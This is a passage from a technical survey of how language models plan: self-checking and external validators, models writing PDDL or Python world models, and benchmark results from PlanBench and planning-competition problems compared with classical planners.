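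In their checking prompt, Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the PDDL rules and told it to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the state that follows. Their best Blocksworld result also used eight worked examples of checking and a majority vote over five checks. To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, they removed them one after another on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, without examples or voting.

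| Checking prompt | Solved |
|---|---|
| First plan, before any checking | about 56% |
| Rules and three instructions | 79.5% |
| Three instructions without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only told to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only told to evaluate the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

A general request for criticism barely helped. Performance improved when the model had to track the state through the plan, which requires an action-conditional prediction at every step. Bohnet and colleagues removed the instructions to write out states and to look up preconditions together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

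Most of the remaining mistakes were invalid plans that the model accepted. They mattered more on larger problems. On a test set with three to seven blocks, self-criticism reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for VAL. Results also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% on the smaller problems, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open-weight model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

None of these were reasoning models, which often recheck their work without being told to. The o1-preview results suggest that the model's own checks missed many errors, since VAL raised o1-preview's score on long Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98%. The problem remains to some degree in later models. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes advanced models that produce good solutions but often struggle to tell whether they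 are correct. The LongCat team therefore trained its model to judge its own attempts, which also made it better at producing solutions.

Small models show a similar effect. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) found that learning to verify steps improved a model's planning even when it did no checking at test time. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues, however, that reasoning models should recheck only the steps where errors are likely, because they already do so much rechecking.

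Newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B in the plan-validation test from the first section, are also much better verifiers than GPT-4 was. This makes self-checking more useful, but it still can't guarantee that a particular plan is valid.

### When a classical planner is enough

VAL needs a complete PDDL model of the problem, and a classical planner can use the same model to find a plan. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Fast Downward solved all 600 standard Blocksworld problems, with or without misleading names. It took 0.12 seconds per problem on a personal computer, at almost no cost. With ordinary names, o1-preview solved 97.8%, took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per 100 problems. Using a language model in a loop with VAL therefore makes little sense in Blocksworld, except as an experiment.

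Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner can need far less computation when it can solve the problem, but they argue that many real problems don't fit into a single formal model that a planner can search. A space mission, for example, has to satisfy specialists in power, communications and science. Each of them can check a proposed schedule and raise objections, even if nobody could write all their requirements in one planning language. Adding another checker is also easier than extending a planner. In programming, similarly, tests can check a program although no general solver can write one.

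The reply is persuasive for problems like these, but the published tests mostly cover easier cases. Gundawar and colleagues point out that their scheduling tasks can be written as constraint satisfaction problems, for which ordinary solvers exist. In robotics, *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) has a language model propose solutions and an engineered planning system verify them, but this also requires a formal definition of the problem. A better test would use a task with several partial critics and no available solver.

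Some researchers now use the name LLM-Modulo for a different design. In *SokoBench* (2026), a reasoning model writes only the PDDL description of a Sokoban puzzle, and a classical planner finds the plan. This is closer to what Kambhampati and colleagues argued against, because the language model translates the puzzle and contributes no ideas for the plan.

### Who predicts the consequences

In the original loop, the language model doesn't have to predict what any action does. VAL computes each new state from the PDDL effects, so the critic's model is the world model and the language model only proposes plans. If the language model misjudges an action's effects and proposes an invalid plan, VAL rejects it and the loop needs another round. The language model still benefits from understanding what actions do, because otherwise few of its plans will be valid.

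When exact rules aren't available, the checker may have to be a learned world model. Li and colleagues used one in their online shopping agents, which simulated a purchase before making it. A learned checker makes mistakes too, and they matter most when valid plans are rare.

Suppose a checker accepts every valid plan and 10% of invalid ones. If 20 out of 100 proposals are valid, it accepts those 20 and 8 invalid ones, so 71% of the accepted plans are valid. If only 2 are valid, it accepts those 2 and about 10 invalid ones, so only 17% of the accepted plans are valid. More rounds give the planner more chances to find a valid plan, but they don't improve these percentages. On hard problems, where few proposals are valid, a learned checker would have to reject nearly every invalid plan for its accepted plans to be reliable.

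## Can the language model write the world model down instead?

VAL can check a plan only if somebody has already written the rules of the domain. A language model can draft those rules by describing all the actions once, in PDDL or a programming language such as Python. Ordinary software then computes the result of each action, so the model doesn't have to predict it during planning. A classical planner, a search program or a verifier can use the description.

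Writing the world model down changes the kind of mistake a planner faces. A prompted model may get one transition wrong and a similar one right, whereas a false rule gives a wrong prediction whenever it applies. But once somebody corrects the rule, the mistake doesn't recur.

### Drafting, running, comparing and repairing

Most systems of this kind use some version of a four-step loop:

1. Drafting: the language model reads a description of the environment, or records of it, and writes the rules.
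2. Running: a program loads the rules and reports syntax errors and crashes.
3. Comparing: a person or a program checks what the rules predict against recorded transitions, test cases or common knowledge.
4. Repairing: the language model receives the discrepancies and rewrites the rules.

The comparison is necessary because a false rule can run without errors. In *BYTESIZED32*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 96 text games in Python. Each prompt contained a specification of the new game and one complete hand-written game as a template. GPT-4 then had up to three chances to repair its code, with only Python's error messages as feedback.

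| Measure | First draft | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ran without errors | 28% | 57% |
| Short runs that were physically accurate | 43% | 51% |
| Games that a person could win | 30% | 38% |

The short runs had at most three actions. GPT-4 judged their accuracy, and its judgments closely matched those of two human experts. Repairs doubled the share of games that ran but improved accuracy much less. Among games with at least some accurate runs, average accuracy was 58% before the repairs and 62% after. Some wrong rules cause no error in Python. One game required the player to put the soil back into a hole before burying a treasure box in it, and another let the player carry water without a container.

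### Corrections from people

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had people make the comparison. GPT-4 wrote PDDL for 41 actions in three domains, including a household with a one-armed robot. It wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the kinds of fact it had introduced, each with an explanation in English. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because an early action can depend on a kind of fact introduced only in a later one. For example, GPT-4 might not add whether a cupboard is closed to the list until it writes the action for opening one.

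Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's files. Only three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as a rule that let the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on it. The students described the factual errors in ordinary English, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own files. When given GPT-4's errors to correct, it did not fix all of them and sometimes introduced new ones.

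Guan and colleagues then used the corrected rules in three ways on 48 tasks.

| Planner | Household (27 tasks) | Logistics (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 had an English translation of the same rules in its prompt, so missing information about the actions doesn't explain its low scores. This supports Guan and colleagues' view that language models are better at describing what actions do than at finding the right sequence of them. Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal into PDDL.

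### Thought of Search

The language model can also write the rules as ordinary code. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) ask it for two Python functions. The successor function takes a state and returns every state reachable by one legal action. The goal test returns true or false depending on whether a given state meets the goal. A simple search program needs only these two functions and an initial state.

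In the Game of 24, a state is the list of numbers still to be combined. If 6 and 4 are left, the successors are 10, 2, −2, 24, 1.5 and 0.67. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results, so the initial state has at most 36 successors. Each of those has at most 18, and each of the next has at most 6. The whole tree therefore contains at most

1 + 36 + (36 × 18) + (36 × 18 × 6) = 4,573 states,

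which a program can search in a few milliseconds.

An earlier version of the work, *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), includes a conversation with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open-weight model. The model's first goal test checked only whether the first number in the list was 24, so it would have accepted a state with 24 and 1 left over. The user asked how many numbers a goal state contains, and the model corrected the test. In five trials, it needed two exchanges on average to produce a correct successor function.

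The search program then solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles in the collection and proved that the one remaining puzzle has no solution. All of this took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as one call to GPT-4. Tree of Thoughts solved 75% of a sample of 100 puzzles, and it can need 60 calls to the language model per puzzle, or about 82,000 for the collection.

The final version of the study covers four kinds of problem. The written functions solved every problem after a few calls to the language model, whereas the methods that query it during the search needed hundreds of thousands of calls.

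### Tests in place of a human expert

*Thought of Search* relies on an expert to read the code and point out mistakes. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replace the expert's comments with tests. A successor function is sound if every state it returns can follow from the current one, and complete if it returns all such states. Unsound functions lead to plans that fail, and incomplete ones can miss plans that would work.

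The tests use a few states known to meet or miss the goal, and a few transitions known to be legal. They can also include a quick check that every transition must pass. In the Game of 24, for example, the check is that each move leaves exactly one number fewer. When a test fails, a program sends the language model the state that caused the failure and asks for an explanation and a corrected function.

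With these tests, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls for each of five kinds of problem, including the two calls that produced the first drafts. GPT-4 with a human expert had needed 2.2 to 3.8 calls on four of those kinds. GPT-4o's finished functions solved every test problem of four kinds and 93% of the Sokoban puzzles. Two calls were enough for 502 Blocksworld problems.

In Blocksworld, the code that GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, including the largest, wrote for unstacking a block checked that the block was clear but not that the hand was empty. If the hand holds C while A is on B, this code lets the hand take A as well, which overwrites C and removes it from the state. If the goal doesn't mention C, a search for the shortest plan may choose this impossible move because it saves putting C down.

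Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is right. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that let the player walk, or push a box, into a square that already held a box. The function passed all the tests but solved none of the puzzles. With an optional check that no two objects share a square, the model's finished functions solved 82%.

Cao and colleagues also left out large problems that a simple search could not solve in reasonable time. Such problems are hard even with correct rules. PDDL has an advantage over arbitrary Python code because planners such as Fast Downward can derive a heuristic from the PDDL files, while somebody has to supply one separately for the Python code.

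### Agents that write PDDL

PDDLCoder (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) writes both PDDL files without human help. It works like a coding agent, choosing at each step whether to edit a file, check the syntax, run Fast Downward or request comments on the resulting plan. The comments come from a separate call to a language model, which receives the plan and the original description but not the PDDL, so it can flag a plan that makes no physical sense even if the PDDL allows it.

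The test has 106 problems from four domains. The descriptions name the actions but omit their preconditions and effects. A simulator with the true rules executes the final plan. PDDLCoder has no access to the simulator before then. The table compares PDDLCoder with direct planning, in which the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasons step by step and writes the plan itself.

| Domain | Problems | Direct planning | PDDLCoder |
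|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| Moving rings between pegs | 30 | 97% | 93% |
| Satellite | 36 | 56% | 94% |
| All | 106 | 74.5% | 89.6% |

PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems in total, but 14 of those were in the satellite domain, so its advantage was largely limited to that domain. Direct planning produced no working plan for problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest one. With the same model, NL2Plan, an older automatic method for writing PDDL, solved only 45.3% of the problems.

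Without the comments on plans, PDDLCoder solved 73 problems instead of 95, and its success rate with rings and pegs fell from 93% to 40%. The rules often let the robot take a ring from underneath another. Fast Downward can't detect this kind of error, because it plans with the same false rules. Nine of PDDLCoder's 11 failures were plans that satisfied its own PDDL but failed in the simulator.

The results also depend heavily on the language model. Gemma 4 31B solved 61% of the problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 53%. Llama 4 Scout solved none, mostly because it could not produce valid syntax. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

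*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pipeline. A language model drafts the PDDL, reads the planner's error reports and chooses which of several specialised prompts should revise the files, for up to four rounds. With GPT-5.4, the pipeline solved 90% of PlanBench's Depots problems and all the problems in three other PlanBench domains, far more than GPT-5.4 solved alone. The pipeline made no difference with Gemini 3 Flash, because Gemini already solved about 97% or more alone.

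Writing PDDL can also make a capable model do worse. On Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, the pipeline reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%, but GPT-5 mini improved from about 13% to 34%. The two Gemini models could evidently solve many puzzles whose rules or starting positions they could not reliably express in PDDL.

The pipeline also gave GPT-5.4 no clear benefit on scheduling tasks, such as finding a slot that is free in several calendars. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these are constraint problems, where the difficulty is satisfying many conditions at once and the order of actions matters less. GPT-5 mini scored the PlanBench and scheduling results by comparing each plan with a reference answer. When it judged the same Depots results three times, the pipeline's score varied by 10 percentage points, but the perfect scores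 in the other three PlanBench domains did not change.

### Learning the rules from recorded play

If nobody can describe the rules, a language model can try to infer them from recorded transitions. WorldCoder (2024) explores an environment and writes Python code that reproduces what it observes. PoE-World (2025) writes many small programs and combines their predictions using learned weights. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write one complete program for each of four Atari games, then compares these programs with PoE-World and a prompted model.

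Most moments in a game show only ordinary movement, so Mind-Studio prioritizes transitions with less common events, such as a collision or an object appearing. The prompt contains these transitions in compressed form and a file describing the objects, the controls and fixed features such as walls. The language model writes several candidate programs, and Mind-Studio keeps the one that best predicts transitions left out of the prompt. Dong and colleagues also tried sending prediction errors back for repair, but the gains were inconsistent, so they left this step out of the planning tests.

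In those tests, a language model chose actions after seeing each action's predicted effect over the next 8 or 16 frames. A prediction counted as correct only if it gave the player's exact final position. The table shows accuracy over all the candidate actions, averaged over five planners.

| Game | Prompted model | PoE-World | Mind-Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 7% | 36% | 91% |
| Alien | 2% | 28% | 34% |
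| Skiing | 5% | 24% | 27% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 22% | 9% | 19% |

The prompted model's lead in Montezuma's Revenge is misleading. With Qwen3-Coder as planner, its predictions were correct 99% of the time when the player did nothing, but never when the player moved left or right. Mind-Studio's program was correct about half the time for those two moves.

A program can also fit the recorded play without capturing the general rules. In a separate test on the recordings its examples came from, the Montezuma program correctly predicted the result of the recorded action 51% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 16% on recordings of a player who chose actions at random. For Alien, accuracy fell from 67% to 16%, but for Assault it fell only from 100% to 98%.

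Better predictions had little clear effect on the planner's success. Dong and colleagues compared pairs of world models that differed in accuracy but had the same planner and game. The more accurate model led to a better result in 16 of 56 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse one in 12. This is weak support for their view that accuracy is a useful guide to success, and each result comes from a single run. Even perfect predictions did not guarantee a good score. In Assault, Qwen3-Coder scored 84 with Mind-Studio's program and 21 with predictions from the real game.

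### Where written and prompted models fail

A written model takes more computation at the start and almost none per prediction afterwards. PDDLCoder processed an average of 173,000 tokens of input and wrote 33,000 tokens for each problem, compared with 2,500 and 7,400 for direct planning. It also wrote new rules for every problem, which wastes much of the potential saving. Writing the rules saves computation when many problems share them, as in Blocksworld, or when a search needs thousands of predictions. For a single decision on an unfamiliar website, prompting a language model for predictions probably takes less computation.

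Software also applies the rules consistently. A correct program carries over every unchanged fact exactly, so it doesn't make the copying errors that prompted models make in long rollouts. It can track a number the environment never displays, such as the one Grok 4.6 got wrong in Saban and colleagues' audit, provided the language model has worked out that the number exists and how it changes.

Some hidden facts, such as what is in an unopened fridge, don't follow from any rule, so no program can work them out. Guan and colleagues' method assumes that the agent has explored everything before it plans. Mind-Studio's programs predict only one outcome for each action, so they can't represent chance, and an action that looks safe can fail when an enemy moves at random. A prompted model can at least estimate what is likely, and a planner can combine such estimates with coded rules, as LLM-MCTS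 does.

A person can read a written rule and notice a missing precondition before any plan depends on the rule. With a prompted model, the only comparable check is to try many states and actions and look for wrong answers. But reading the rules takes effort. The hand-written games in *BYTESIZED32* average more than 600 lines of code, even though they cover tasks as simple as boiling water.

Written rules can also leave out things that matter to the user. Some of the household instructions in Guan and colleagues' tests specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate, which the PDDL could not express. GPT-4's own plans followed the order, although many failed for other reasons. Fast Downward sometimes produced legal but odd plans, such as leaving a knife on a toaster.

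This limitation is likely to be most serious on web pages and in conversation, whereas the experiments in this section all use environments with a limited set of objects and actions. In an online shop, a program could reliably add up the prices in the basket and compare the total with a budget, but it couldn't work out which products a new search would return. In a negotiation, it could record the offers made so far, but few rules determine what the other person will say next. A planner could use code to track the basket and the offers, and a prompted model to predict the search results and replies.

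## How well do language models plan unaided?

A language model can also write a complete plan from the rules, the initial state and the goal, without help from a search program, a planner or a checker. Software such as VAL scores the plan only after the model has finished. PlanBench has been a standard test of this ability since Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues first described it in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022).

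### How PlanBench works

PlanBench uses PDDL descriptions of standard planning domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics (moving packages by truck and aeroplane) and Depots (moving crates by truck and stacking them with hoists). A program generates random problems in each domain, and templates turn the facts and actions into English sentences such as "the red block is clear".

The prompt describes the actions and their restrictions, gives one or more solved examples (none in the zero-shot version), and ends with a new problem. Another program converts the model's answer back into PDDL actions so that VAL can check it. Any plan that works counts as correct, even if it differs from the one a classical planner found.

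PlanBench now has eight kinds of task. The table includes the first scores of InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The 2022 results did not cover two of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | InstructGPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find a plan that reaches the goal | 5% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find the cheapest such plan | 3% |
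| Plan verification | Judge whether a plan works and identify any fault | – |
| Plan execution | Give the state after a sequence of actions | – |
| Replanning | Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 5% |
| Plan generalisation | Apply the pattern behind an example plan to a new problem | 10% |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem that needs only the first part of the example plan | 14% |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal in a different form | 60–77% |

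InstructGPT-3 did well only on the task where it could copy the whole plan from the prompt. It failed 86% of the time on plan reuse, which required it to copy the beginning of the example plan and then stop. The original GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 plan-generation problems, or 0.6%.

These problems were not hard for people. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants one Blocksworld problem each from the same set, and 39 wrote a valid plan. Of those 39 plans, 35 were as short as possible, although participants were not asked for the shortest plan.

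### Predicting the state after a sequence of actions

The plan-execution task is PlanBench's most direct test of action-conditional prediction. The model receives a state and a list of actions and must write out every fact in the final state. It doesn't have to choose the actions, so it only needs to follow the rules.

In one example, the red block is on the blue block and the yellow block is on the orange block. The only action is to unstack the yellow block from the orange block. GPT-4 correctly wrote that the hand holds the yellow block and that the orange block is now clear. But one error made the whole answer wrong. GPT-4 wrote that the blue block is clear, although the same answer placed the red block on top of it.

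The next table compares Valmeekam and colleagues' later results for this task in Blocksworld with those for the two planning tasks.

| Model | State after the actions | Any valid plan | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | 31.8% | 34.3% | 33% |

Neither model scored higher at predicting the outcome of a given plan than at finding a plan, although prediction sounds easier. This is partly because a prediction counts as correct only if every fact in it is right. The correct state in the example has six facts, and a model that got each one right 83% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 33% of the time. A model that wrongly lists the blue block as clear can still produce a working plan if the plan never uses that block.

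GPT-4's similar scores therefore don't show that it found its plans by predicting their outcomes. InstructGPT-3 seems not to have found most of its plans this way, since it wrote a valid plan about ten times as often as it gave a correct final state.

Later models are much better at this kind of prediction. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's scores on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions in six domains. GPT-4o averaged 93% on questions about the state after an action and 57% on questions about whether a plan is valid. However, choosing from a list is easier than writing out a full state. Every domain score is also a multiple of ten, so there may have been only ten questions of each type per domain.

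*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) tested prediction and planning in the same environment, a grid of rooms where an agent walks, turns, opens doors and carries objects. The prompt gave all the rules and every object's position. In the prediction task, the model received a sequence of actions and had to give the agent's final position and direction. The table shows how often four of the seven models were right on a single attempt, by the number of actions.

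| Model | 1–3 actions | 7–10 | 16–25 | 26 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 90% | 56% | 18% | 68% |

Even GPT-5.4's 47% implies few mistakes per action. By the compounding rule, a model with 97% accuracy per action would complete 26 actions without a mistake about 45% of the time. However, the task is easier than PlanBench's because the model doesn't have to report what happened to any other object. If nothing blocks the agent's path, the model can find the answer by counting steps and turns.

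All seven models did far better at predicting than at finding a route to a target object. For the four strongest, planning success collapsed beyond a certain solution length, and solution length mattered more than grid size. This may be because the models favor L-shaped routes, with two straight stretches and one turn, which two Claude models tended to propose in their written reasoning. Such a route is close to the shortest when it is clear, but a longer one is more likely to hit an obstacle. Malek and colleagues left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults, so more reasoning might have improved the scores.

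Keeping better records may not be enough to close this gap. Huang and colleagues, who found that handling single steps and handling reachability are separate abilities, also had models keep files of visited states, dead ends and states still to explore. Seven of the eight models were no more accurate overall with these files than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Blocksworld scores from GPT-3 to o1

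PlanBench's most widely used set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compiled results for successive models, and the table shows their zero-shot scores.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% |
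| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% |
| o1-mini | 57% |
| o1-preview | 98% |

This was a large improvement on GPT-3's score of less than 1%, but GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3 Opus. Including a solved example in the prompt often lowered scores, from 63% to 47% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 40% to 23% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The sharpest rise in scores came in September 2024 with o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues found in a follow-up that it also solved 94% of 200 Logistics problems. But its score fell to 24% on Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The number of reasoning tokens stopped rising as the problems got longer, so a limit on reasoning may have lowered its score.

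Recognising that no plan exists was harder still. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. o1-preview identified 27 of them as impossible and returned an empty plan, without explanation, for another 19. For the remaining 54, it wrote a full plan that could not work. Earlier models almost never recognised an impossible problem.

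Other reasoning models of the period often wrote plans that failed partway through. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), 73% of the actions in o1's plans were executable, compared with 56% for a Llama model based on DeepSeek R1 and 14% for Llama 405B. Executable actions don't necessarily lead to the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved 63% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42%, even though a larger share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actions were executable.

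### Recent PlanBench scores

The most recent PlanBench results come from La Malfa and colleagues, who compared their PDDL-writing pipeline with the same models working alone. They averaged three runs of 50 problems in each domain. These domains did not include Blocksworld with ordinary names, which they tested separately with GPT-5 mini.

| Model, unaided | Depots | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.3% | 49.3% |
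| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% | 96.8% |

GPT-5.4's scores are surprisingly low for a 2026 model, since o1-preview solved 94% of the Logistics problems it was given in 2024. In La Malfa and colleagues' own tests, the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77% over four PlanBench domains, two of them with misleading names, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28%. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it did little reasoning before it answered.

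The scores are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 mini judged these plans too and could reject a valid plan that differed from the reference answer. GPT-5.4's Logistics score varied by 10 points between repeated judgements. But the same judge accepted nearly all of Gemini 3 Flash's plans, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's low scores. Gemini 3 Flash's scores are already close to the maximum, so PlanBench's ordinary problems are a poor way to compare the strongest models.

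### A harder test with 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues built a much harder test from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a regular contest between planning programs. They generated 45 new problems in each domain, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. The Blocksworld problems have 5 to 477 blocks, whereas those in PlanBench's standard set have at most five.

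Each language model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and could not use tools such as a code interpreter. VAL checked every plan.

Corrêa and colleagues ran three classical planners on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows the number of problems solved.

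| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (operating a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
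| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| All 360 problems | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, and GPT-5 matched LAMA. Among older models, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Google's earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 161 and 233.

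Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 36 more problems in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but 25 fewer in the other six domains. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, slightly more than Gemini did.

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where plans repeat the same few actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Spanner is difficult for many classical planners. The agent collects spanners along a one-way path to a gate, where it has to tighten several nuts, and each spanner works only once. Many heuristics ignore that actions can use things up, so they count one spanner as enough for every nut. If the agent reaches the gate with too few spanners, it can't go back for more. A language model that understands the rules can avoid this by collecting every spanner on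 the way.

The models trailed most clearly in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer than half as many problems as LAMA. These problems involve up to 29 rovers, which have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner stays there, so an early mistake can make the goal unreachable. A classical planner probably has an advantage because it can systematically explore many sequences of pushes.

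These problems leave out some of the difficulties of planning in practice. The prompt includes the complete rules and initial state, and every action has only one possible outcome. On an unfamiliar website, an agent would first have to find out what the buttons do, and might have to act before it knew everything that mattered. The results show how well a model can plan when given an exact description of the environment, but not how well it can produce that description itself.

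### Plan length and computing cost

Earlier models struggled even with short plans, but the 2025 and 2026 models have written several valid plans with more than 200 actions. The longest, which GPT-5 wrote for a lift problem in Miconic, had 1,729 actions.

Language models need far more computing power than classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that solved 157 of 360 planning problems, needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than a classical planner, even when they solve as many problems.

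Language models can outperform classical planners on problems that are unusually hard for the planners. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, a domain in which robots carry objects between rooms. It took about 102 seconds per problem. Fast Downward, with a limit of 300 seconds, solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers. But the researchers had chosen these problems to overload classical planners, so the result is weak evidence about typical problems.

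### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is usually much harder, because the planner has to rule out every shorter one. They judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage on that task.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan length is easy to calculate. Removing each block on top of a goal block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each goal block after the first then takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one problem, block 3 has to go on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

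The table shows how many problems Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA solved, and how many of their plans were the shortest possible.

| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro: solved | Gemini 3 Pro: shortest | LAMA: solved | LAMA: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block in a very high tower | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| One goal block in every tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Two goal blocks in every tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
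| More and higher towers, more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 61 of the 174 problems, and 43 of its plans were the shortest possible. The longest of these had 788 actions. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved at most one problem.

This result is weaker evidence against classical planning than it appears, because the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Bohnet and colleagues had also designed most of the problems so that each tower could be cleared separately. A short program written for these problems could exploit this to produce the shortest plans directly, but a general planner has to search for them.

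Gemini 3 Pro did worse with two goal blocks in every tower, where the shortcut no longer worked. The shortest plan then moves some goal blocks straight onto the new tower instead of putting them on the table first. Gemini often missed these direct moves, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

On the largest problems, the model usually failed to produce a valid plan. For one problem that needed 1,614 actions, it wrote only 16 actions. Its successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per action, so a plan of 500 actions would need roughly 23,500. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens, which suggests that the model was reaching a limit on how much it could work out.

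### The newest models on less familiar problems

Strong results on PDDL problems don't carry over to every kind of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topology, meaning how things connect and enclose one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, averaged only 4.2% on *MindTopo*'s planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.8%.

Every model scored lower on these planning tasks than on the reasoning tasks, but the gap was smaller for the strongest ones. GPT-6 Astra's planning score was 84% of its reasoning score, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

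## Is this planning or the retrieval of plan-like text?

A model can produce a valid plan by working out what each action leads to, or by remembering how people solved similar problems. VAL accepts the plan either way, so the scores in the previous section don't show which method the model used. The difference matters most on unfamiliar problems, where remembered solutions help less. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by disguising familiar problems, tampering with the reasoning text that models learn from, and editing models' internal activity.

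### The retrieval view

In the 2024 paper that proposed the LLM-Modulo loop, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models retrieve plans approximately. On this view, a model reassembles text about planning from its training data without working out whether the pieces fit together.

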